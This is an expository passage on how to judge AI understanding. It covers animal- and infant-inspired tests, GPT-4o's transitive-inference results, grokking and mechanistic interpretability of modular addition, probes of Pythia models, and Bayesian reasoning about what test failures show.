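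*Staying on Task* describes the models as understanding the task but getting lost, and the scores on individual tasks partly support this. At the greatest length, the DeepSeek model was still 96% accurate on arithmetic but only 26% accurate on transforming a table. Length alone can't explain such a large difference, so an evaluator would have to test the table task at a short length before deciding whether the model got lost or never knew how to do it.

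## Giving AI systems tests built for animals and infants

Some AI researchers have borrowed tests made for animals and babies because, unlike letter counting, long sums and the Tower of Hanoi, these tests don't depend on written instructions. The researchers hope to measure an ability without also measuring how well a system handles questions written for people.

### A simulated arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated laboratory for this purpose. The AI system controls a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across, and sees the arena from the ball's position. Green and yellow balls serve as food and earn points, and the green ones also end the round. The system loses points as time passes. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the round in failure. Researchers can add walls, see-through barriers, ramps and blocks that the system can push.

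Researchers can use these parts to rebuild many classic animal experiments. In a detour task, the agent has to go around a barrier to reach food. In a test of delayed gratification, one green ball rolls down a ramp before two yellow ones, and an agent that grabs the green ball ends the round and loses the other two. Tests of object permanence hide the food behind a wall, and in some tasks the lights go out at intervals. The full set has 300 tasks in three versions each, arranged in ten levels from fetching visible food to using tools.

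The test tasks must differ from the training tasks because an agent that has practised a particular maze may have learned only "go left, then right". Developers entering the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, were therefore given the arena and its objects but not the test tasks. They knew only that animals could solve the tasks and that no new kinds of object would appear. An agent could still pick up a shortcut in training, but the shortcut should fail on some of the new tasks. The organisers have since published the tasks, so anyone repeating the test on a newer system has to check that the system hasn't trained on them.

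The competition attracted 61 entries. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The developers of the winner, Trrrrr, also rewarded it for moving upwards, so it looked for ramps.

### Children in the same arena

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared agents entered in a competition with children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks online using arrow keys. The researchers first excluded 7 of 59 children and 24 of 54 agents for doing badly on the four simplest tasks. This check was sensible because an agent that can't steer towards visible food will fail to find hidden food, whatever it knows about hidden objects.

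The remaining 52 children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the remaining 30 agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food and choosing between foods. The children did better on the other eight levels, though both groups found tool use hard.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from comparing nearly identical tasks. The agent Trrrrr could reach food inside a Y-shaped fence, but it failed when it started inside the fence and the food was at the tip. The researchers consider this change irrelevant and suspect that the agent was using a shortcut. But the change may matter, because an agent inside the fence may have to turn away from the food to get out. Changing the arena's colours is a cleaner test, because colour has nothing to do with the route. The agents' scores on a simple food-fetching task differed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling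 were oddly coloured.

Even without language, the tasks made other demands. The children's scores fell into two loose groups, which matched how often they played joystick games rather than their age, so the arena was partly measuring experience with video games. The researchers gave children twice as long as the agents to allow for slower reactions. The agents also received their own speed as numbers, while children had to read it off the screen.

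At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible for people. Researchers need to check this because they often overestimate what people can do. In 2002, a crow bent a piece of wire into a hook, but children don't reliably think to do this until they are eight to ten.

### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a command, such as Go(10) to move forward ten units or Turn(-90) to turn left. It had three attempts at each task, or 12 per level.

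The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and a few in levels 5, 6 and 8, but scored close to zero on most of the harder levels. They did not beat the ten best competition agents on any level, and the children did better than the models throughout. Giving the models a worked example had no consistent effect. GPT-4o improved on two of the three easiest levels, while Gemini got worse on two. Mecattaf's team concluded that the models may lack physical common sense that children have.

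The movement controls are a serious problem for this conclusion. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then rolled past it. They got one new picture after each command, so a model that turned halfway round could miss food it had turned past. They could send only 30 commands per task, whereas the children were limited only by time.

The instructions made aiming harder still by requiring the models to turn at least 25 degrees at a time and to send turns and moves separately. Suppose the food is 20 units away and 12 degrees to the right. A model that goes straight ahead will miss it by about 4 units. To aim properly, it has to use two commands, turning 42 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, whereas a child can make the same adjustment by tapping an arrow key.

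Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty with steering may have masked the models' reasoning on some tasks. Having adults play with the same commands, pictures and limit would be a good control. If the adults also failed to reach hidden food, the models' failures would be weak evidence that they lack object permanence. The results are also a poor guide to current systems, because models have since become much better at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although those games don't involve steering through a three-dimensional space.

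### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

A test based on surprise involves no steering. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts experiments on infants into short animations in which simple shapes move around and collect objects. The viewer watches eight introductory videos and then a ninth that either fits them or doesn't. For example, a shape might keep going to the same one of two objects. In the ninth video, the objects are in new places, and the shape goes either to its usual object or to the other one. Other tasks test whether the viewer expects a shape to take an efficient route, or to choose a goal it can reach over one it can't.

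Infants look longer at events that surprise them. Researchers calculate a neural network's surprise from how far the video departs from the network's predictions. They compare the surprise caused by two matched endings, much as the grammar studies compared the probabilities of two matched sentences.

Neuroscience News' *Infants Outperform AI in “Commonsense Psychology”* describes an experiment in which 11-month-olds watched the videos over Zoom. The infants expected shapes to pursue particular objects rather than particular places, and to move efficiently. Neural networks trained for the comparison did not capture these expectations. The study's abstract reports only these two expectations in infants, although the benchmark covers others, so the result doesn't show that an infant would get a perfect score. The objection that Bogartz and colleagues raised about the drawbridge experiment also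 applies to longer looking here, unless familiarity with the earlier videos can be ruled out as the explanation.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) used a statistical model with built-in assumptions about agents and their goals, instead of a network that learns everything from videos. Success with such a model shows that these assumptions are enough to pass the benchmark, but not that a system can learn them by watching. The failure of the video-trained networks shows only that those networks had not learned them. Those networks were much earlier systems than the large models of 2026, and neither study shows how a current model that can watch video would do.

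### Rane and colleagues' five principles

*Position*, the 2025 paper that recounts the experiments with matching chimpanzees and counting macaques, recommends taking general methods from animal research as well as particular tests. Rane and colleagues propose five principles:

- Design controls as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
- Check whether success survives a change of materials.
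- Study the kinds of mistakes as well as the score.
- Distinguish what a subject does from the mechanism that produces it.
- Adapt the test to the subject, while noting the subject's limits.

Meerkats show why behaviour should be distinguished from the mechanism behind it. Adults give young pups injured prey to practise on, and do this less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching because it looks like teaching, but most definitions of teaching also require the adult to have some idea of what the pup knows. Rane and colleagues suggest using the term "functional theory of mind" in the same way when a model passes story-based false-belief tests and nobody knows how.

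They applied the principles to transitive inference, which means working out from "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Owen" that Leo is taller than Owen. Researchers have reported behaviour of this kind in pigeons, rats, monkeys and even wasps. GPT-4o first answered short questions about letters. It then received longer lists, in which six statements linked seven items, and had to compare every pair. The draft that Rane's team submitted for review gives these results:

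| What GPT-4o compared | Correct |
|---|---|
| Letters, in short questions | 100% |
| Animals listed in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals listed in the reverse of their real order | 78% |
| Words whose order it had to learn trial by trial | 40% |

The drop to 78% is weak evidence against the model, because people also do worse when a list contradicts what they know. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 99 people statements that ranked nine animals by weight. Those who got a shuffled ranking were less accurate than those who got the true one, particularly when the right answer contradicted the animals' real weights.

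### The trial-by-trial task

The last row of the table comes from a task that researchers use with animals. With invented words, it works like this:

1. The researchers put seven unrelated words in a secret order, such as lamp, river, spoon, cloud, brick, towel, piano.
2. They show GPT-4o two neighbours from the list, such as "spoon" and "river", and ask it to choose one.
3. They answer "correct" if it chose the word that comes earlier in the secret order, here "river", and "incorrect" if it didn't. Then they show another pair.
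4. They go through the six neighbouring pairs ten times each, in mixed order, which makes 60 trials.
5. They test the model on two words that it has never had to choose between, such as "river" and "towel".

The test leaves out the words at the ends of the list. "Lamp" was correct every time it appeared and "piano" never was, so a subject could choose between them without any idea of an order. "River" was correct against "spoon" but wrong against "lamp", and "towel" had a similarly mixed record. (The draft is not quite consistent about this, since it also mentions test words up to six places apart, and only the two end words are that far apart.)

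GPT-4o learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials each, but chose correctly in only 40% of the new pairs, roughly chance. Rane's team concluded that the model had no transitive inference ability that generalised across tasks.

GPT-4o had every fact it needed but didn't combine them. The paper's best argument is that confusion about the procedure can't easily explain this failure, because the model remembered the feedback and used it to choose correctly.

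However, the feedback doesn't imply that the words have an order. The pairs could work like rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own experiments with small networks in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. A network that has learned only the neighbouring pairs has learned everything its training required. Whether it also infers an order from them shows how it tends to generalise, which is different from what it is able to do.

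### Two ways of learning an order

A pigeon learns the pairs through gradual changes in its brain. GPT-4o's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it can use the feedback only by rereading it. Geerts and colleagues compared these two kinds of learning in small networks trained on neighbouring pairs.

Networks that learned one fixed order by adjusting their parameters did better than chance on pairs that weren't in their training. Networks that had to read a new order from their input each time learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They learned to make transitive inferences only when their training included pairs that weren't neighbours. Copying would produce the same results as GPT-4o's, with success on the practised pairs and chance on the new ones. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was copying, because it is far larger than these networks and has had much more varied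 training.

Adjusting parameters helps because a network can give each word a number and choose the word with the higher number. To get all the neighbouring pairs right, it must give "lamp" a higher number than "river", "river" a higher number than "spoon", and so on. The same numbers then give the right answer for "river" and "towel".

This method also gets more accurate as the words get further apart. Suppose neighbours differ by 1 and each comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The network will be right about 69% of the time for neighbours and 98% for words four places apart. A solver that works through the links one at a time gets less accurate with distance. If it gets each link right 95% of the time, it will be right about 81% of the time over four links (0.95⁴).

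Russin and colleagues tested 22 open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the models compared things they already knew about, such as countries' populations, accuracy rose with the distance between the items. When they had to rely on written statements about the heights of made-up people, accuracy fell with distance. Fifteen of the 18 models in this comparison showed both patterns. Writing out the steps helped with the made-up people, and longer distances generally took more writing. Forty human participants also showed both patterns. Their accuracy rose with distance for pictures they had learned through feedback and fell for new pictures with the clues on screen.

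GPT-4o's results don't fully fit this, since it did better at longer distances on all of Rane's written lists, even the random strings. Russin's team shuffled their statements, but if Rane's were in order, GPT-4o might have compared the items' positions in the list instead of following the links.

An earlier experiment with people suggests that learning the pairs quickly might even be a disadvantage. Participants who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs deliberate memory, before learning a short list later did better on new pairs than a comparison group. Each group had only 11 people, but the result fits the idea that memorising separate pairs can interfere with learning the order behind them.

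### What the result supports

GPT-4o didn't have a general ability to make transitive inferences, if that means one that works in any format. But it had some ability, because it was right 92% of the time with random strings, where knowledge of animals couldn't help. A task that doesn't state any relation may suit a language model about as badly as a written exam suits a pigeon. Rane and colleagues themselves advise adapting the test to the subject, which counts against taking the 40% score as evidence that the ability is missing.

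A pigeon's success doesn't necessarily show that it can make transitive inferences, either. Drake University's *relational learning* describes experiments in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on each item's reward history. The pigeons had evidently been passing in different ways. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, questions the wider claim that animals make transitive inferences.

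In *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues devised a control for reward history. Before teaching macaques and people a seven-item list, they gave both groups a block of trials with only the last two items. The second-last item therefore earned many rewards, which should have made it attractive later if subjects chose only by past rewards. The extra rewards did not disrupt their learning of the list.

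That control and several others could show why a language model fails the trial-by-trial task:

| Change to the task | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Say that the words have a fixed order | If the model now passes, it had not assumed that there was one |
| Let it write out its reasoning before choosing | If it now passes, it needed more steps to combine the pairs |
| State the same six pairs in sentences | If it still fails, learning from feedback isn't the main difficulty |
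| Train its parameters on the pairs, then test it in a new conversation | If it now passes, the way it learned the pairs made the difference |
| Add many extra trials with "towel" and "piano" | If it now prefers "towel" to "river", it is going by past rewards |
| Give people the same messages | If they also choose at chance, the task is a poor test of the ability |

The first change is the easiest to make, and there is some evidence that such a hint helps. Geerts and colleagues asked seven language models to imagine the items in written problems either on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest did better with the number line, and the advantage was largest when the stated order contradicted real-world knowledge. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so the advantage didn't come from written reasoning. But the circle may have misled the models, which could account for part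 of the difference.

Several of Russin's 22 models write out their reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o does not do by default. But these models also received the pairs as written statements, so their results don't show whether a later model would pass the trial-by-trial task.

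## A small network that learned its rule before its score rose

GPT-4o's failure on the trial-by-trial task did not show what the model was doing with the word pairs. Researchers can sometimes find out how a network gets its answers by examining its parameters and internal activity, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They have done this unusually thoroughly for small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks.

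A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. This is an example of modular addition, which adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a modulus of 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. This modulus gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113). The researchers trained a network on 30% of the pairs and their answers, without giving it the rule, and tested it on the rest.

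The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. This continued for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training sums. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". An evaluator who tested the network at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

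### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, as a clock does, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It stores each angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry. If w is the angle of one step round the circle, then:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
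- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. For 10 + 3, the identities give:

- cosine: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sine: −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the coordinates of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The method doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

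The network then scores every possible answer c by calculating cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. With 113 numbers on the circle, the numbers next to the right answer score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score. So the network uses several circles at once, each with a different angle for one step. The table adds a second circle to the clock example, with steps of 150 degrees.

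| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Circle with 30-degree steps | Circle with 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.87. With two circles, the right answer scores 2 and the closest wrong answers score 1. Nanda's network used five circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

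The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its predictions became much worse when they removed the contribution of any one of the five circles, and improved when they removed everything except the five circles. This is strong evidence that the circles produce the answers.

### How the rule formed while the score stayed low

The same technique let Nanda and colleagues follow the method as it developed. They used two measures of loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce:

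- **Restricted loss** is the network's error when only the five circles contribute to its answers. It falls as the general method takes shape.
- **Excluded loss** is its error on the training sums when the five circles are missing. It rises if the network comes to rely on the general method even for sums it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Error on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
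|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Forming the general method | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Removing memorised answers | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the second phase, the network's test score showed almost no sign of the change inside it. The change probably came from weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training. The general method needs smaller parameters than thousands of stored answers do, so once it works, removing the stored answers reduces the penalty. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never made the late jump in test score. With enough training sums, they learned the seen and unseen sums at the same time.

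*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the memorised answers act as noise that heavily hampers the general method until they are removed. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference, and they list it alongside task demands and too little room for computation as a reason a system can fail at something it is able to do. This seems to fit the network at epoch 9,000. At epoch 2,000 the general method had barely begun to form, so the network failed mostly because it lacked the ability. Restricted loss also kept falling during the last phase, so the method was still improving while the score rose.

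Nobody could have taken these measurements during training, because they depend on knowing which five circles the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues add that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. Their measures explain an earlier failure very well but would be little help in assessing a half-trained network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the same account and proposes networks with less room to memorise, predicting that they will skip the long delay.

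### Several methods in one network

Other networks learned the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a modulus of 59 and varied the network's design. Some networks used the method described above, which they call the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. This point lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre. Each other answer has its own line, so the line a midpoint falls on gives the answer.

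The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The networks got around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer to only about a third of the sums, but all the circles together got every sum right.

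Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Clock and Pizza networks can both score 100%, so even a perfect score doesn't show which method a network has learned.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a weaker method could spoil the results of a better one in the same network. This is possible, but Zhong and colleagues mainly found parallel copies of a method correcting each other's errors. The memorised answers in Nanda's network are a much clearer example of interference.

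### Whether an unhuman method counts

Unlike people, Nanda's network adds by multiplying sines and cosines. Some critics take any such difference from human thinking as a sign that a system lacks real competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this attitude "mechanistic chauvinism". They think a system can add if it has learned a general procedure, whether or not people use it, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. By this standard, the network could add modulo 113 at the end of its training but not at epoch 1,000.

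Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought may be the right yardstick, since the only undisputed examples of thinking with language are human and language models learn from human writing. They reply that human thought is a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes its physical basis in the brain, no computer can have that ability, and there is nothing left for an experiment to discover. This is a convincing argument against requiring a brain, but a critic could still require a human-like procedure.

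Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) take roughly that position in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They apply LAPITHS, their framework for judging claims that an AI system thinks like a person, to Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo's team object that producing the same outputs as people doesn't show that a system uses the same mechanisms, and they call inferring one from the other the "ascription fallacy".

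They scored Centaur on a task in which a player chooses one of two rockets, lands on one of two planets, and then chooses an alien who may have treasure. Each rocket usually goes to one particular planet, and the chances of finding treasure slowly change.

| What the score measures | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its mechanisms match theories of human learning | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| How wide a range of abilities it has | 0.25 | 0.37 |
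| How closely its behaviour matches people's | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Overall | | 0.42 |

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five ordinary language models information about how the game's rewards work. The best of them predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur, with an average error of 0.54 against Centaur's 0.51. Guessing would give 0.69. When the researchers removed information about the current round's reward, the errors of the two models they report rose to 0.67 and 0.69. This weakens the comparison, because those two models had relied heavily on that information.

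The objection to Centaur doesn't depend on this experiment. Centaur's developers trained it to match people's choices, so it would match them whatever its mechanisms were. But being human-like is different from understanding. Da Pelo and colleagues say that an aeroplane can't explain how birds fly, because it flies differently. It still flies, which was French's point about the seagull test. Among other requirements, Centaur failed to show a memory limited to three or four items. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of human thinking, but a larger memory is no reason to deny that a system understands the game.

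A better reason not to say that Nanda's network understands is that it is so narrow. It can't accept a number above 112 or use a different modulus. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can work out what would happen on a clock with ten hours, and Woodward's account requires the ability to answer "what if" questions of this kind. The network has learned a general rule for its 12,769 sums, but that falls far short of understanding addition.

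### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more generous. They propose three grades of understanding, each tied to something that researchers can look for inside a model:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has an internal feature that responds to the same thing in many forms. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge.
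- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects such features into facts, and may update them as things change. The Othello network did this with the positions of the pieces.
- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces a collection of stored facts with a procedure that generates them. Nanda's network is the main example.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it brings many facts under one principle and applies that principle to new cases. They accept that its understanding is "crystallised", or fixed when training ends, rather than "fluid", which is the ability to work out a new principle on the spot. The ARC puzzles are meant to test fluid understanding, and the ten-hour clock also requires it, so the disagreement is partly about whether the crystallised kind counts as understanding.

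Their scheme grades the mechanism behind a particular answer instead of the whole model, which suits language models because they use many mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of 92 with separate calculations that the total ended in 95. Beckmann and Queloz say that good mechanisms sometimes reinforce one another and are sometimes outweighed by worse ones. A model may therefore deserve different grades for two sums that look equally hard.

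### Abilities that form early in larger models

Nanda's network had only one layer and one task, but working out its method still took a lot of manual effort. Researchers who study larger models usually only check whether a probe can find information inside the model before the model's answers show it.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks of up to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Probes could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the network couldn't yet produce it. Billa also examined the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. On a logic task, the pattern of its internal activity changed about 49,000 training steps before its answers improved, while easier tasks showed no gap. This result is only a hint, because the logic test had 26 questions and the model's final score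 was 50%. The measure can detect that something in the model is reorganising, but it can't identify what the model is learning.

The best evidence concerns grammar. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the last step of a language model, the readout, which turns internal activity into a score for each possible next word and must itself be learned. After 512 of about 143,000 training steps, a probe of Pythia-6.9B's internal activity could classify the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt did little better than chance, so the first probe's success depended on something the model had computed.

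He's team then trained small models that differed in how fast the readout learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the models' answers caught up with the information inside them. This supports the idea that a slow readout caused the lag.

The result affects Hu and Frank's easier grammar test, because the sentence probabilities it compares also come from the readout. A model that scores at chance very early in training may therefore already have information about grammar that its score doesn't reflect. This gap is largest at that stage and closes later on several tasks, so it can't explain every failure of a more fully trained model. Saying that the early model knows the grammar also seems too strong, because it represents the subject as plural but can't yet use that to choose a verb.

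### Structures that do little work

A researcher can also find a convincing structure that contributes almost nothing to a network's answers. Nanda's network stored its numbers on six circles but used only five. One of Zhong's Pizza networks also had six circles. The three main ones reached 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three reached only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the second set helped early in training and then fell out of use. All six were visible in how the network stored its numbers, so a researcher who only looked for circles would have overestimated the second set's importance.

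Millière and Rathkopf give the same warning about language models. The usual check is to alter the structure and see whether the answers change. The board inside the Othello network passed this check, as did the "thinks" direction in the false-belief experiments.

Many structures that probes find inside a model may not affect its answers. Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each in *Lagged Coupling*. From the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly, but the models' answers took much longer to reflect it. Xun then pushed each model's activity in the direction the probe had used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no clear effect on the answers. In four it made them worse, and in one it improved them.

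This result means that a successful probe is weak evidence of an ability on its own. It doesn't prove that the models ignored the information, because Xun tried only one simple kind of push at one place in each model, and the direction that is easiest for a probe to read may not be the one the model uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) asks researchers to show what information is present, where it becomes available, how the model constructed it and whether the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues came close to showing all four for modular addition, but most probe studies of larger models address only the first two.

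## When a failure is evidence that understanding is missing

Few systems are as easy to take apart as the network that learned clock arithmetic. Usually an evaluator has only a failed test and must decide how much it counts against the system. Babies didn't lift the cloth, dogs searched behind the wrong screen, small language models couldn't say which of two sentences was better, and reasoning models made illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi. In each case somebody offered an excuse, and the excuses share one form:

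1. The system failed the test.
2. The test demanded something besides the ability in question.
3. So the failure may not show that the ability is missing.

The word "may" makes this a weak conclusion. Nearly every test requires something besides the understanding being tested, if only the ability to read the question, so the same argument applies to nearly every failure. To say that a failure *does not* show that understanding is missing, a researcher also needs evidence that the extra requirement caused the failure.

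Even with that evidence, the argument doesn't show that the ability is present. The moving container spoiled the test for dogs, but a dog that couldn't keep track of hidden objects would have failed it too. The case that small models have grammatical ability is stronger because they passed a different test.

The argument from failure has a similar gap. As Grzankowski and colleagues describe it, a system with an ability should succeed at any type of task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one should make us less confident that the system has the ability. But if a test makes extra demands, the ability alone isn't enough to pass it. They conclude that a failure is evidence against the ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the system having it. This is slightly too generous to the system, because a failure can make the ability less likely even when there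 is a good alternative explanation.

### How much a failure should change the odds

Imagine 200 systems, half of which have the ability. The test is confusing, so 60% of the competent systems fail it, along with 95% of the others. That makes 60 failures by competent systems and 95 by incompetent ones. If an evaluator knows only that a system failed, the chance that it is competent drops from 50% to about 39% (60 in 155).

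Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With C for competence and F for failure:

P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given not C) × P(not C)]

Now suppose an easier format cuts the failure rate of competent systems from 60% to 10%, while 95% of the others still fail. A system that fails now has a 10 in 105 chance, or about 10%, of being competent. Removing a demand therefore helps sceptics as much as enthusiasts, because a failure is much harder to blame on the test's format. Hu and Frank prefer to call such a test "purer" rather than easier.

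The bottom row of this table shows what happens if half of the incompetent systems also pass in the new format, for instance by guessing between two answers.

| Format | Competent systems that fail | Others that fail | Chance of competence after a failure | Chance of competence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing | 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |
| Cleaner | 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Easy to guess | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |

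An excuse can at most make a failure worthless as evidence. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being competent, and 95% of incompetent systems fail the test. If the test were so confusing that 95% of competent systems failed too, a failure would leave the chance of competence at 95 in 190, or 50%. A failure could raise that chance only if competence made failing more likely, as when a witness in a Turing test loses by knowing too much. Otherwise, evidence that the ability is present has to come from elsewhere, usually from a test that the system passes.

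The conclusion also depends on how likely the system was to have the ability before the test. If only 10% of such systems have it, one that fails the confusing test still has about a 7% chance of having it, and if 90% do, the chance is about 85%. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything in an experiment and still disagree about whether the system has the ability, because they started with different estimates.

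Further failures count as new evidence only if the same flaw in the tests can't explain them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system understands, and that a system fails each test 60% of the time if it understands and 95% of the time if it doesn't. Failing two unrelated tests lowers the chance that it understands to about 29%, and failing three lowers it to 20%. But if the same confusing question appears in all three, a system that understands and fails once will probably fail every time, so the chance stays near 39%, where it was after the first failure. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) recommends a varied set of tasks for this sort of reason. A single task may be too narrow to establish an ability, or so badly suited to the system that it hides an ability the system has.

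These rates are invented, and for most tests nobody knows the real ones. Researchers can sometimes estimate how often competent subjects fail by testing subjects who certainly have the ability, such as adults in the simulated arena.

### What can get in the way

Millière and Rathkopf sort the outside factors that can spoil a language model's performance into three kinds.

| Outside factor | Human comparison | Cases |
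|---|---|---|
| Task demand | A child who adds well misreads a sum told as a story | Questions about grammar; nested clauses without examples; scrambled alphabets, if counting is the obstacle |
| Too little computation | A student needs pen and paper for a problem | Huginn with one pass through its loop; models that must answer without written steps |
| Interference | A bilingual child's other language gets in the way of a vocabulary test | Memorised answers in the clock-arithmetic network; perhaps networks with several methods at once |

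An evaluator can reword a question or allow more steps, but interference is hard to remove without changing the network or training it further. Someone who only wants correct answers has little reason to excuse errors caused by interference, because the network will keep making them.

Millière and Rathkopf decide whether something is an outside factor by asking which parts of the system caused the failure. The failure counts against the ability if those parts also produce the system's successes, and not otherwise. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of the system's internal workings that evaluators seldom have. With the scrambled alphabets, nobody has shown whether GPT-4 used the same parts to find a letter's neighbour as to recognise that two changes were alike.

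### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, using examples from neural networks that label pictures.

- Limit machines like people. Changes too small for people to see can make a network label a cat as a dog. But the network receives exact pixel values, while people look through eyes that lose detail. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the network, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and people who saw the picture briefly also took the cat for a dog.
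- Limit people like machines. Networks labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "black and white bars". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but below a certain size their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same pieces, which researchers had selected by testing people. With pieces selected by testing the network, its accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

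In all three cases an apparent difference between people and machines shrank or disappeared, but Firestone stresses that fair tests can also confirm a difference. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support, so clumsy hands may explain the dropping. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, and their vocal tracts might explain that, so in the 1970s researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain that failure, so it was much stronger evidence of a real difference between chimpanzees and people.

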